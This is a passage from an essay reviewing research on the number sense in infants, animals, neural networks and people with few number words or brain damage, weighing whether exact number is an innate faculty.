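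Even perfect estimates, with a *w* of zero, would not supply the idea of a successor, which is that every whole number has exactly one next number, reached by adding one, and that this never ends. A perfect pair of scales always shows which pan is heavier, but nothing about the scales implies that there is a next weight. A mind with perfect estimates and good general reasoning might well discover successors, perhaps by noticing that one extra object always makes the smallest possible change, but its reasoning would then have added something that the estimates did not contain.

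The philosopher Christopher Peacocke says the approximate number system represents a quantity as "roughly that many", which falls short of a number concept in three ways. It doesn't pick out one specific number, it doesn't use a standard notation such as numerals, and it doesn't let us reliably recognise the same number on two occasions. Finer estimation would largely fix the recognition problem, at least for moderate quantities, but it wouldn't provide a notation. A digital mind with a Weber fraction of 0.01 would therefore be much better than us at estimating the size of crowds, but that precision wouldn't bring it any closer to arithmetic.

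### Newborns and older infants

Babies can't say which group is larger, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009), in *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, tested 48 newborns, two days old on average, at a Paris maternity hospital. For two minutes each baby heard syllables in runs of a fixed length, such as one syllable four times, a pause, and then another syllable four times. The sounds then continued while the baby saw four pictures of coloured shapes, one after another. Two pictures had as many shapes as a run had syllables, and two had a different number.

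Each pair of numbers had its own group of 16 babies. Fifteen of the 16 looked longer at the matching pictures when the numbers were 4 and 12, and 15 of 16 did when they were 6 and 18. Only 11 did with 4 and 8, which could easily be chance. At a ratio of three to one, the size of the numbers made no difference, as Weber's law predicts.

Matching sounds to pictures matters because syllables have no surface area or colour. The researchers also made runs with more syllables last as long as runs with fewer, so that babies could not rely on total duration, and kept the size and spacing of the shapes the same whatever their number. But under these controls, twelve syllables come faster than four and twelve shapes cover more of the screen, so a baby who linked fast sounds with large areas could match them without any sense of number. Newborns may be able to make such links. In a later experiment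 by Maria Dolores de Hevia and colleagues, newborns reacted when a stream of beats and a visible object both grew or both shrank, but not when one grew and the other shrank.

Another 50 babies did not finish or were excluded, most of them because they fussed or fell asleep, so the results describe about half of those who began. Such losses are common in studies of newborns. The observers who timed how long the babies looked did not know which picture was on the screen.

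The best-known experiment with older infants is by Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke (2000). Six-month-olds who had grown bored with displays of the same number of items looked longer when the number changed between 8 and 16, but not when it changed between 8 and 12. In later experiments, infants of this age could also tell 16 from 32 but not 16 from 24. Since 16 differs from both 8 and 24 by eight, but the infants could only tell it from 8, they were evidently responding to the ratio, not the difference. They show the same limit with sequences of sounds.

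Infants quickly get better at telling quantities apart. Newborns need a ratio of about one to three, six-month-olds one to two, and nine-month-olds two to three. People reach nearly adult precision in adolescence, when they can tell apart quantities in ratios such as 10 to 11, according to *Number-action coupling across the lifespan*, a review by Prabhu, Giraud and colleagues (2026). The system may be innate, but it keeps developing after birth, and the improvement in the first year comes before children know any number words.

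Some evidence suggests that infants' brains handle number separately from other features of a scene. For *Distinct Cerebral Pathways for Object Identity and Number in Human Infants* (2008), Izard, Dehaene-Lambertz and Dehaene recorded electrical activity from the scalps of three-month-olds as they watched sets of objects. A change in the number of objects produced a different pattern from a change in the kind of object. The split resembled one in adults and four-year-olds, whose sense of number depends on areas in the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain.

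Recent work has found limits to what newborns can do. In *Newborns' Asymmetrical Processing of Order From Sequentially Presented Magnitudes*, Arioli, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) tested whether newborns notice that quantities are rising. In the first experiment, 22 newborns saw growing sequences, such as 4, 12 and 36 rectangles, until their interest faded. They then saw 5, 15 and 45 rectangles in both rising and falling order. Thirteen looked longer at the falling order and nine at the rising order, which is no evidence that they noticed the difference.

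In the second experiment, the items also grew in size as they grew in number. Of the 22 newborns who had become used to rising sequences, 17 now looked longer at the reversal, compared with only nine of another 22 who had become used to falling sequences. In a third experiment, with single shapes that changed in size, newborns again failed to detect the order. They therefore succeeded only when number and size changed together. It is unclear how much number contributed to that success, since the total area of the items grew ninefold at each step.

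Detecting order is harder than matching because the baby has to remember one display while looking at the next. In the study with syllables, the sounds were still playing when the pictures appeared, so the babies did not have to remember them. Newborns may have a sense of number but be unable to hold an estimate in memory for long.

Prabhu and colleagues also describe an experiment by de Hevia's group in which 48 newborns saw the number of items change while a hand opened or closed. The babies looked longer when more items went with a wider hand, but only if the hand was biological. Other newborns, some only 11 hours old, associated small numbers with the left and large numbers with the right. These links fit a theory that number, space and time share one system for magnitude, built to guide action. If so, the number sense may be one use of a broader sense of more and less.

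### Chicks that had never seen anything

Chicks are better subjects than human babies for testing innateness. They can walk and choose soon after hatching, so researchers can control everything they have seen, whereas even a two-day-old baby has had two days of seeing and hearing. Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues (2024), in *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, hatched chicks in darkness and then placed each one between two screens of flashing dots for five minutes. One screen switched between 4 and 12 dots, while the other stayed at 4 or stayed at 12. The size, spacing, total perimeter and spread of the dots changed at random on both screens.

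The 45 females spent more time near the screen where the number stayed constant, and the 41 males spent more time near the one where it changed. The researchers had predicted this because earlier studies had found that male chicks are more drawn to novelty. Everything except number varied on both screens, so a chick that noticed only area or density would have had no reason to prefer either.

The effects are modest, and the male preference only just reached statistical significance. Males and females had opposite preferences, which would have mostly cancelled out if the researchers had pooled the sexes. The result therefore depends on the sex difference being real, which the earlier studies give some reason to believe. The chicks' first choices showed the same pattern, so they probably did not learn to tell the displays apart during the test. The numbers in the displays had a ratio of one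 to three, which human newborns can also distinguish.

### Neurons that respond to number

Some neurons in the brains of monkeys and crows respond most strongly to a particular number of items. A neuron tuned to five fires most for five dots, less for four or six, and less still for numbers further away. Because neurons tuned to nearby numbers have overlapping responses, close numbers produce similar patterns of activity, which would explain why animals confuse them.

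In *Number Faculty Is Rooted in Our Biological Heritage*, the neurobiologist Nieder (2017) compares these cells to the "place cells" that respond when an animal is in a particular location. He emphasises that they are present even in animals with no training on number. Researchers have also recorded such neurons in humans and in chicks 8 to 12 days old. Monkeys have them in the prefrontal cortex, while crows and chicks have them in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region that biologists compare to the primate prefrontal cortex.

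Some neurons that carry information about number don't respond most to one particular number, but fire steadily more, or steadily less, as the number of items rises. The review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes evidence that this summation code may be the more general mechanism, and that it may even explain the cells that do respond most to one number. The two codes could also coexist in different groups of neurons.

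### Is it really number?

Tali Leibovich and colleagues argued in 2017 that researchers should speak of a sense of magnitude rather than a sense of number. More dots usually means more total area, higher density or a longer outline, and no single picture can rule out all such cues. For example, 8 dots of 2 square centimetres each cover the same area as 16 dots of 1 square centimetre each, but the smaller dots then indicate the larger number. Experimenters vary the cues from trial to trial so that no single cue is reliable, but a sceptic can suggest that the infant or animal combines several.

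The chick experiment is a good answer to this, since the cues varied in the same way on both screens. In *Spontaneous perception of numerosity in pre-school children*, Anobile, Guerrini and colleagues (2019) let preschoolers choose what to go by, and in two kinds of test the children went by number, not area or density. *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019) reports comparisons in which number was the main influence on people's judgements, but features such as area also affected them.

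In *Numbers, numerosities, and new directions*, the philosophers Clarke and Beck defend the usual view, that the number sense represents number, against 26 commentaries on their 2021 article. They distinguish a radical objection, that the number sense does not represent number at all, from a modest one, that the brain works number out from area, density and similar cues. Even if the modest objection is right, we could still have a number sense, just as we can see distance even though the brain works it out from the angle of our eyes.

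Their best evidence against the radical objection is that people judge a display to contain fewer items when lines join pairs of dots into dumbbell shapes, even if they have been told to ignore the lines. This happens with displays of 12, 24 and 48 circles, far more than parallel individuation can handle. It also happens when the connection is an optical illusion. Joining dots changes what counts as one item without reducing the dots' area.

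Only number depends on what we count as one thing. In their example, the people who enter a restaurant may be one party, four couples or eight diners, but their total weight is the same however we describe them. A system that responded only to area or density would not need to distinguish between these ways of counting.

Some commentators replied that number loses its advantage over area once researchers measure perceived area instead of physical area. Clarke and Beck answer that such studies often put number in strong conflict with the other cues, which makes people less sensitive to number. This dispute is about how much number influences a judgement, and it gives little support to the idea that people and animals don't perceive number at all.

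### The quantical and the numerical

Núñez accepts that babies and animals can tell quantities apart but denies that they are dealing with numbers. He gives seven criteria for numbers: they are exact, they apply to things of any kind, they express how many things there are, they mark positions in an order, they have definite relations to one another, they combine through operations such as addition, and people refer to them with symbols. He proposes the word "quantical" for abilities that concern quantity but don't meet these criteria, and keeps "numerical" for those that do.

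He compares arithmetic to snowboarding. Snowboarding requires balance and the ability to steer by sight, both of which evolved, but it also depends on boards, ski lifts, lessons and years of practice, so nobody would call balance an early form of snowboarding. In the same way, he says, arithmetic requires the ability to tell quantities apart, but that ability does not develop into arithmetic without culture.

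Núñez's evidence includes a survey of 189 Aboriginal Australian languages, which found that 139 have no number word above "three" or "four". If exact number were part of our biology, we might expect it to be as widespread as language. He also thinks researchers read too much into what trained animals can do. Teaching a monkey to match quantities can take more than 20,000 trials, after which it is right 75% of the time when the quantities are in a ratio of three to four. In his view, grasping "eight" means treating it as always different from seven, not just usually.

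Nieder replies that the brain is a product of evolution and could not acquire a number system unless it were predisposed to do so. Evolution often gives old structures new functions, and he thinks brain circuits for quantity came to be used for numerals in this way. He points out that wild animals use quantities without training, that humans and other primates use corresponding brain areas, and that damage to those areas in people disrupts counting and calculation. Núñez answered in the same journal issue that he had never denied the role of the brain. He wrote that snowboarding is also "rooted in our biological heritage", so the phrase does not resolve their disagreement.

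Nieder and Núñez both think that animals discriminate quantities and that culture plays a part in exact arithmetic. They disagree about whether exact arithmetic develops from the older ability to discriminate quantities. The snowboarding comparison seems unfair to Nieder, because telling 8 things from 16 is about number, as arithmetic is, while balance is not about snow. The effects of brain damage also suggest a closer connection than a mere precondition would need. But Núñez is right that nobody has found exact number without symbols or long training, and the argument about digital minds depends on exact number, since Sotala's creature could be excellent at estimating quantities and still be unable to do mathematics.

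Clarke and Beck take a third position, that the approximate number system represents numbers, including ratios between whole numbers, but imprecisely. One reason is that people can use its estimates in something like arithmetic. In a study by Hilary Barth and colleagues, preschoolers watched a set of dots disappear behind a cover and then judged whether the hidden set was larger or smaller than a new one. There were up to 58 dots, too many to remember one by one, so the children must have stored an estimate of the total. There is also evidence that animals divide number by time to work out a rate, such as how often food appears.

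The philosopher Tyler Burge suggested that the system represents only "pure magnitudes", a notion from ancient Greek mathematics that covers lengths and weights as well as numbers. Clarke and Beck object that pure magnitudes include irrational ratios, such as the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side, and that there is no evidence the system can represent those. They also concede that the system is not sensitive to successors, and that learning public number symbols lets people do things they could not do before.

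### Number in image networks

Even if the number sense is innate, it need not have evolved specifically for number. Researchers can test this idea using artificial neural networks that recognise images. In 2019 Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder took a network that had learned only to classify photographs and showed it 336 pictures, each containing 1 to 30 dots. Of the 37,632 units (artificial neurons) in its last main layer, 3,601 responded to particular numbers, with response curves much like those of neurons in monkeys.

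In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths of AlexNet, a well-known image network. This destroyed what the network had learned, but it still contained number-selective units. The group published the full study in 2021, and KAIST, the South Korean university where they worked, suggested that innate abilities could arise from the statistics of the brain's wiring without learning.

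Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the number-selective units in Nasr's network are a statistical accident. The original test used seven pictures for each combination of number and drawing style, and a unit counted as number-selective if its response varied with number but not with style. When Zhang and Wu used 20 pictures per combination, about 2% of units passed, and with 80, none did. In a randomly initialised network, 12.8% of units passed with seven pictures per combination, and this share also shrank as they added pictures.

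This is a serious criticism of counting units, but the test becomes stricter as pictures are added. With enough pictures, even a tiny effect of drawing style becomes detectable, so a unit can fail despite carrying plenty of information about number. Still, when Zhang and Wu trained a network specifically to recognise numbers of dots, about 60% of its units passed with 100 pictures per combination. That network was right 95.6% of the time on familiar kinds of picture, but only 64.2% of the time when dot sizes varied 50% more. It stayed accurate up to four dots.

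A better question is whether the activity of all the units together reveals number. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to pick which of two pictures had more dots, using the activity in AlexNet. Training AlexNet on photographs barely changed the classifier's accuracy, which was 84.5% with the untrained network and 85.4% with the trained one.

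Training did make a difference when number and proportion conflicted. For example, three white dots out of four is a higher proportion than five out of ten, although five is the larger number. On pairs of pictures that conflicted in this way, a classifier for proportion scored 49.9% with the untrained network, which is chance, and 60.6% with the trained one. Young children also do badly when number and proportion conflict and improve as they grow older.

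Cho and colleagues looked for the reason in how the networks encode the two quantities. We can think of the activity of all the units as a point in a many-dimensional space. Changing the number of dots moves the point in some directions, and changing the proportion moves it in others. Training increased the angle between these directions in all 12 networks they studied, which made it easier to read one quantity without interference from the other. The same separation appeared in networks that learned without labels, and in some that had seen only computer-generated images.

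Other studies also indicate that learning matters. Wang and Varma (2026), in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, followed the network ResNet-50 as it learned to classify 1.28 million photographs. Early in training, its internal responses to pictures of one to nine items did not show the human pattern, in which numbers are easier to tell apart when their ratio is larger. The pattern emerged as training went on, though it was weak for the most varied pictures. Wang and Varma conclude that visual experience may provide a number line without specific training on number. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* also reports that the units in an untrained network mostly prefer the smallest or largest numbers, while real neurons cover the middle of the range more evenly.

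Together, these results make it plausible that a rough sense of number needs no number-specific design. A layered visual system may produce most of it as a by-product, and ordinary seeing may refine it. If so, the number sense is a poor example of a faculty that evolution or an engineer had to add specifically. It fits better with the possibility that faculties form in a digital mind without anyone planning them.

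The networks still leave much unexplained. In the experiments with AlexNet, the researchers had to train a separate classifier to use the information about number, whereas the chicks acted on it the first time they saw dots. Image networks also process only images, so they cannot explain how a two-day-old baby might match twelve syllables to twelve shapes.

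## How do children get from that sense to exact numbers?

Shortly after their second birthday, many children can recite the number words up to about "ten" and touch the objects in a row one by one as they recite. But they do not yet know what most of the words mean, and learning this takes them about another year and a half.

Psychologists follow this progress with the give-a-number test. In the version that *Early number word learning* describes, the experimenter puts a pile of toy cars in front of a child and asks the child to give one to a puppet. The experimenter raises the number by one after a correct answer and lowers it by one after a mistake. A child who gives two cars correctly at least two times out of three, but fails at least that often when asked for three, is a "two-knower". A child who can give five is a cardinal-principle knower, or counter for short. The cardinal principle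 is the rule that the last word of a count gives the number of things counted.

*Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2004), the paper that Sotala relied on, describes what children do at each stage. One-knowers hand over a single penny when an adult asks for one. If the adult asks for two, three or five, they grab a handful, and the handful for "five" is no larger than the handful for "two". According to *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations* (Carey and Barner, 2019), children figure out how counting works at the age of three and a half to four, after the two- and three-knower stages.

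Counters also correct their mistakes differently. Suppose a child is asked for four things, gives six, and then counts them. A counter takes some away, but one-, two- and three-knowers almost always add more, even though they have just counted past four.

Children in Western Europe, Russia, China and Japan go through similar stages, but at different speeds. Chinese and Japanese have no grammatical plural, and children who speak them become one-knowers several months later than English-speaking children, although they learn the count list just as early. Some dialects of Slovenian have a grammatical form for exactly two things, and children who speak them learn "one" and "two" sooner than children whose dialects lack it. The Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, learn to count much later than Americans. In *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition in an indigenous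 Amazonian group*, Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022) tested 100 Tsimane' children aged 4 to 11 and found that they also memorise the count list later.

### Carey's bootstrapping account

Carey calls the process "bootstrapping", by which she means learning that ends with more powerful concepts than it started with. For number, it has four steps:

1. The child memorises the count list as a string of sounds in a fixed order, like "eeny, meeny, miney, mo".
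2. She learns the first few words separately, much as she learns the difference between "a" and "some". Parallel individuation, the system that tracks a few objects at once, supplies the small sets. For example, she might store a pair of fingers in memory as a model for "two" and apply the word to any set that matches it one for one. This way of learning stops at the system's limit of three or four objects.
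3. She notices that two orders run in parallel. Moving from "one" to "two" in the list goes with adding an object, and so does moving from "two" to "three".
4. She generalises. If a word names sets of *n* things, the next word names sets of *n* + 1. "Five" now means one more than four, though she has never had a mental picture of exactly five things.

Carey calls the result a "qualitative change" because the child can now represent whole numbers for the first time. This supports Sotala's view that number transforms a mind, though Carey attributes the transformation to learning.

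The approximate number system has no role in these four steps. Other psychologists, including Dehaene, think children first understand number words by linking them to the system's estimates. Carey and Barner reply that children who are not yet counters, and about half of those who have recently become counters, guess at random when estimating sets of more than four. In one experiment, Carey and colleagues trained 60 young counters to pick which of two groups of animals was "ten". The children learned the training pictures, but with new animals in new arrangements they chose correctly only 40% to 52% of the time, even when the other group had 20 or 30 animals. They could see that the groups differed in size but had not connected "ten" with a rough impression of ten things.

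Children eventually connect the two, which helps them judge whether an answer is plausible. Carey and Barner also mention small correlations between the precision of children's estimates and their arithmetic skill. The estimates seem to make exact numbers more intuitive once a child has learned them.

### Jan's way of counting

In *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) argue that the fourth step assumes what it should explain. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the number words up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both conclude that the next word always means one more. Fran then learns ordinary English counting, but a "diabolic parent" teaches Jan that "none" comes after "nine", followed by "one" again. Jan therefore calls ten biscuits "none" and calls both eleven and twenty-one biscuits "one".

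Jan follows the rule as strictly as Fran does, moving to the next word whenever someone adds a biscuit. Yet Jan has only ten numbers, arranged in a circle like the hours on a clock, whereas the natural numbers have a beginning and never repeat. The rule therefore cannot be what gives Fran the natural numbers.

Rips and colleagues accept that nobody teaches children Jan's system, but say that Fran then owes her success to something else, her knowledge of how to continue the list past the words she has memorised. They also doubt that children would reject a circular list, since children learn the days of the week. Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, objected that her critics misunderstood what a precursor is. She has a point, because small sets can contribute to the concept of number without containing its whole structure, though the rest must still come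 from another source.

The grammar of number words may help children learn exact numbers. In English, the words from "one" to "nine" recur after "twenty", "thirty" and so on, and a child who notices this can produce number words that nobody has taught her. In a study of American four- and five-year-olds, those who had mastered such a rule were more likely to believe that numbers never end. But mastering the rule was not directly linked to knowing that one can always add 1, so grammar is probably only part of the answer.

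A computer model by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman suggests another part. Their paper, *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, treats the meaning of each number word as a small program that the learner builds from simpler operations, including operations on sets, stepping along a list, and recursion, which lets a program call itself. Given number words paired with sets, the model passes through stages like those of children, then switches to a recursive program that works for the whole list. It could also learn a circular system like Jan's from suitable examples. The model starts with recursion, so it doesn't create structure from nothing, but recursion has many uses besides number.

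### Is the successor rule innate?

Nativists avoid Jan's problem by assuming that the child starts with more. Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel argued in 1978 that children have innate principles of counting, which guide them as they learn the number words. In 2008, with Alan Leslie, they proposed an innate concept of exactly one and an innate rule for producing the next number by adding one. A child with that rule already expects numbers to go on without repeating, and only has to learn their names in her language.

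In *Why the verbal counting principles are constructed out of representations of small sets of individuals*, Le Corre and Carey (2008) object that children first learn the count list as they learn the alphabet, without attaching any meaning to its order. Children also learn the successor rule late. According to Carey and Barner, children who are not yet counters can't tell that adding one thing to a set of four makes five, and about half of young counters can't either. Children don't show that they understand the rule as applying to every number until around five and a half, a year or two after they learn to count.

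Children have similar trouble with sharing. In an experiment by Olivier Frydman and Peter Bryant, children dealt out 15 sweets equally among three recipients and counted one share. Most five-year-olds could then say how many sweets the others had, but four-year-olds, who were old enough to count, could not. Although they had made the shares equal themselves, they had not seen that equal shares must have the same number of sweets.

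Evidence from the Tsimane' is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rule is innate and matures late. Age and knowledge of number are less closely linked among the Tsimane' than among American children, which makes it easier to test whether the rule comes with age. *Procedures and principles of number* reports that some Tsimane' who could count fully still had a poor understanding of the principles behind counting. How high participants could count predicted their understanding, while age and schooling did not reliably predict it.

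A nativist can still say that children have the rule but take years to connect it with words. Carey and Barner admit this is possible, but see no evidence for it and no explanation of how a child would find the right connection. In *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, Spelke (2017) takes a third position, tracing the natural numbers to natural language. She rejects the assumption, which Carey shares with Gallistel and Gelman, that counting is central to the natural numbers.

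### Adults with few number words

If exact number depends on counting words, adults who lack the words should have trouble with it. The psychologist Peter Gordon tested this in 2004 with the Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon, whose language has words for roughly one, roughly two and many. He asked them to match groups of objects, and they became inaccurate above three.

Michael Frank and colleagues repeated the matching tasks in 2008 and got a different result. The Pirahã matched larger groups perfectly as long as the objects stayed in view, but made errors when the task required memory. Frank and colleagues also found that the words were vaguer than Gordon had thought. When they started with ten spools of thread and removed them one at a time, speakers began using the supposed word for "one" when six were left. They concluded that number words are a "cognitive technology" for keeping track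 of exact quantities across time and place. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later obtained results closer to Gordon's and suggested that the villagers in Frank's study had benefited from earlier training with invented number words.

The Mundurukú, who also live in Brazil, have expressions for numbers up to about five but use them loosely. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues showed Mundurukú speakers dots going into a can and some coming out. The number left in the can was never more than two, so the speakers had words for it, but they did worse as the starting number grew. When they only had to compare or add large groups approximately, they performed much like French adults.

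Neither people uses exact numbers much in daily life, so these studies can't separate the effect of number words from that of culture. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who lived in a culture that uses exact numbers but had no words for them, because they had never learned a spoken or signed language. The four communicated with homesigns, which are gestures they had invented. They had jobs, used money and could compare the value of notes and coins.

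The homesigners held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, but above three they were often slightly wrong. One showed nine fingers for ten sheep. With no time limit, they gave the exact number 44% of the time on cards with more than three items. In another task, which required no gestures, they had to put out as many objects as the experimenter had shown them. They were right 93% of the time for up to three objects and 33% of the time for more. Four hearing Nicaraguans without schooling scored 91% on the larger sets, and two deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94%, so neither deafness nor lack of schooling explains the difference.

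Another of their experiments complicates the picture. The experimenter put between 3 and 20 objects in a box, showed the number on her fingers, and then stirred the objects, left them alone or changed how many there were. When the number had not changed, the homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time. When the number had changed, they never repeated the gesture, and they nearly always adjusted their answer in the right direction. They evidently understood that a large set has an exact number, but had no reliable way to find it. They may have picked up this idea from the people around them who count. The result also fits the nativist view that the idea comes first and number words let people apply it.

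Lack of language may also affect how people represent small numbers. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* studied deaf and hard-of-hearing children, and its result casts some doubt on the usual assumption that parallel individuation needs no language. However, the adult homesigners did well with sets of up to three.

*Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2022) compared people within one culture, the Tsimane'. Their language can express large numbers, but some adults know only part of the counting list. The Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the "Cognitive Technology" of Number Words* describes the method. Fifteen participants could count to between 6 and 20, and another 15 could count past 40. Each saw a line of pebbles and had to make another line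 with the same number. They could match the lines one to one if the new line ran parallel to the first, but had to keep the number in mind if it ran at a right angle.

With parallel lines, the better counters made no mistakes, while the others were right 70% of the time for numbers above five. With lines at a right angle, the better counters became less accurate after 28 pebbles, and the others did so somewhere between 7 and 11. Participants switched from exact matching to estimating at or below the highest number they could count to.

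Pitt and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they call this "unambiguous evidence" that language makes large exact numbers possible. Nobody assigned the participants to learn more or fewer number words, and people who often deal with exact quantities may both learn more of these words and get better at matching. The errors on parallel lines suggest that something besides vocabulary was involved, since pairing off pebbles requires no words. Still, differences in practice alone don't obviously explain why people had trouble matching beyond their own highest count. Experiments with American three- to five-year-olds fit the same pattern, with children matching sets exactly more often once they understood how counting works.

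Spoken words may not be essential. Gibson told Medical Xpress (2022) that fingers would do, provided people have some independent way of representing the number. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language with exactly twenty number words*, da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues (2026) found that Awetý speakers in Brazil count on their fingers and toes and have number expressions that match. The expression for ten means roughly "our hands are complete", and the one for twenty means roughly "our feet are complete". All the speakers who took the counting test stopped at twenty.

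In tests with up to 20 items, 12 Awetý adults averaged between 87.5% and 97% on the tasks that needed no spoken answer. Twelve Portuguese speakers scored slightly higher, but the groups were too small to show whether the difference was real. The Awetý therefore had exact numbers up to the limit of their number words, but the researchers did not test larger sets, which would have shown whether the ability stops at that limit.

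Brian Butterworth and colleagues, however, studied Indigenous Australian children whose languages have few number words, and argued that children can develop exact number concepts without such words. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues treat the question as unresolved. Counting words or some similar system clearly help people greatly to keep track of large exact numbers, but it is less certain whether people need them to have the idea of an exact number.

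### A robot learns to count to ten

Researchers can control which ingredients of number a machine learns from, which they cannot do with a child. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026) used a robot arm that moved a camera over up to ten objects, one at a time. They trained one kind of neural network on the images and the positions of the arm's joints, and another kind on the images alone. Both received the correct numbers during training.

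With a tenth of the training data, the best network that used the arm reached 96.8% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for a network that used only images. Both had already learned to recognise photographs, which helped the network with the arm and hurt the other. Without that earlier training the gap was smaller, 90.1% against 75.4%, and with all the data it nearly closed. Shuffling the joint positions so that they no longer matched the images made almost no difference, so the network was not simply getting the answer from the arm. The researchers think movement gave the learning process a useful structure.

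The networks that used the arm learned one, then two, then three, and scored close to zero on numbers they had not yet reached. Shangguan and colleagues compare this with the stages children go through. But children stop learning numbers one at a time after three or four, when they understand how the whole list works, while the networks kept learning them one at a time and had lasting trouble with ten. The experiment didn't require them to go beyond ten or to understand that another number always follows. It shows that a general learning system can acquire the first part of the sequence without a built-in number module, given labels and objects presented in order, but not how a learner makes the leap that Carey describes.

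### What is left of the number example?

Adults who have few number words partly resemble Sotala's imaginary creature. They are intelligent and can compare quantities, but they struggle to remember exactly nine of something. This supports his claim that a missing faculty can put a field of thought out of reach, because arithmetic is hardly possible for someone who can't tell nine from ten.

The example offers much less support for the claim that such a faculty has to be built in. Children have innate abilities to track a few objects and estimate larger numbers, and perhaps some innate logic. They build on these to learn exact numbers, with the help of a count list that earlier generations invented. If that is right, the best-known case of a faculty that transforms a mind is largely acquired. A digital mind might likewise gain a powerful new faculty by learning a new system of symbols, but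 humans might be able to learn that system too.

Nativists can point out that animals do not acquire exact number even with training. Núñez describes a chimpanzee named Sheba, who needed many years of training to do simple sums with 1, 2 and 3, and another named Ai, who learned to use digits to report how many things she saw. Ai never made the leap that children make after "three" or "four", and each new digit took her about as long to learn as the one before. If culture were enough, a chimpanzee with patient training should eventually see the pattern.

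The reply shows that humans contribute something innate, but it need not be a faculty for number. Carey's account also requires the ability to learn symbols before knowing what they mean and to draw analogies between systems. Chimpanzees may not have enough of these general abilities, which would explain their trouble with grammar as well as counting.

The clearest exception is a grey parrot named Alex. Irene Pepperberg and Carey reported in 2012 that Alex, who could already label sets of one to six things, learned the spoken names of the digits 7 and 8 and learned that they come after 6. He then used the names correctly for sets of seven and eight things without being taught to. This is a small version of Carey's induction, in an animal whose ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago. Like most four-year-olds, Alex did not work out that the numbers never end.

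## What do people with missing or exceptional abilities show?

Some people who function well in daily life cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, and others have great difficulty reading social situations. Bostrom takes these cases as evidence that the skills depend on specialised neural circuitry, since general intelligence would otherwise supply them. Sotala made a similar point with dyslexia, neglect and denial of illness, in a passage on number that he cut from his paper. By the same argument, if one faculty can be missing while general intelligence stays intact, ordinary humans may lack others without noticing.

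Neglect usually follows damage to the right half of the brain, and the patient loses awareness of things on the left. Sotala cites a case from V. S. Ramachandran and Sandra Blakeslee in which a patient looked in a mirror and saw a pen that was on her neglected left side. She knew that it was a mirror and what mirrors do, but when the examiner asked her to take the pen, she said it was behind the glass and tried to reach through. Patients with denial of illness (anosognosia) may be blind or have a disabled arm and not believe it. They make up reasons for bumping into things, or insist that the arm isn't theirs.

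Sotala wrote that such patients otherwise reason normally, but this is doubtful. The psychologist Max Coltheart and colleagues argue that denial of illness requires two impairments, one that disables the arm and another that stops the patient from rejecting a belief the evidence contradicts. If so, the patient has also lost some general reasoning ability. In addition, these patients have lost something they once had, whereas the argument is about faculties that nobody has ever had.

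Lifelong face blindness is a closer parallel. The neurologist Oliver Sacks could fail to recognise his therapist five minutes after an appointment, and he asked friends to wear name tags at birthday parties. According to Nautilus' *The Confabulations of Oliver Sacks*, he did not realise he had the condition until late in life, when he visited his brother in Australia and saw the same trouble in him.

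### Two patients with opposite losses

To find out which abilities depend on separate parts of the mind, neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability X but keeps Y, and another loses Y but keeps X. The first patient alone is not enough, because X might be harder than Y, and a damaged brain may fail at hard tasks first. That difference in difficulty cannot also explain the second patient, who can still do X but not Y.

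*Approximate quantities and exact number words* (Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues, 2003) describes such a pair. BRI was a 45-year-old former secretary with a dementia that mainly affected the language areas on the left side of her brain. LEC was a 76-year-old retired midwife who had suffered bleeding in her left parietal lobe. The researchers gave both women the same tests and compared their results with those of 31 healthy people.

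| | BRI | LEC | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in multiplication | 78% | 6% | 4% |
| Errors in subtraction | 17% | 19% | 2% |
| Extra time per item, naming sets of 1 to 3 | 0.08 s | 0.54 s | 0.02 s |
| Extra time per item, naming larger sets | 1.20 s | 0.84 s | 0.29 s |

When BRI got a multiplication wrong, she often gave the sum instead, answering nine for 4 × 5. Her subtraction was much better, even when the answers were as large as in the multiplications (80 − 8, for example). She was also as accurate as healthy people at judging whether two clouds of dots together outnumbered a third.

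LEC knew her multiplication tables almost as well as anyone, but she could not tell which of two clouds of dots had more, even when one had twice as many. When a single square flashed for half a second, she sometimes said there were two.

The researchers had predicted both patterns. We learn multiplication tables by heart, as phrases, so losing words should damage multiplication most. Most people don't memorise subtractions and instead work them out by manipulating quantities. On this account, BRI had lost much of the verbal system for number, and LEC had lost the sense of quantity, or approximate number system.

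LEC could partly make up for her missing faculty of estimation by using exact arithmetic. In one test, she had to say which of two wrong answers was closer to the correct sum. At first she refused, saying that she was unable to do it. When she did try, she worked out the exact sum and compared it with the two answers. She made few mistakes, but took 1.4 seconds longer than when she only had to pick the correct answer. The clouds of dots gave her no numbers to calculate with, so she had to guess.

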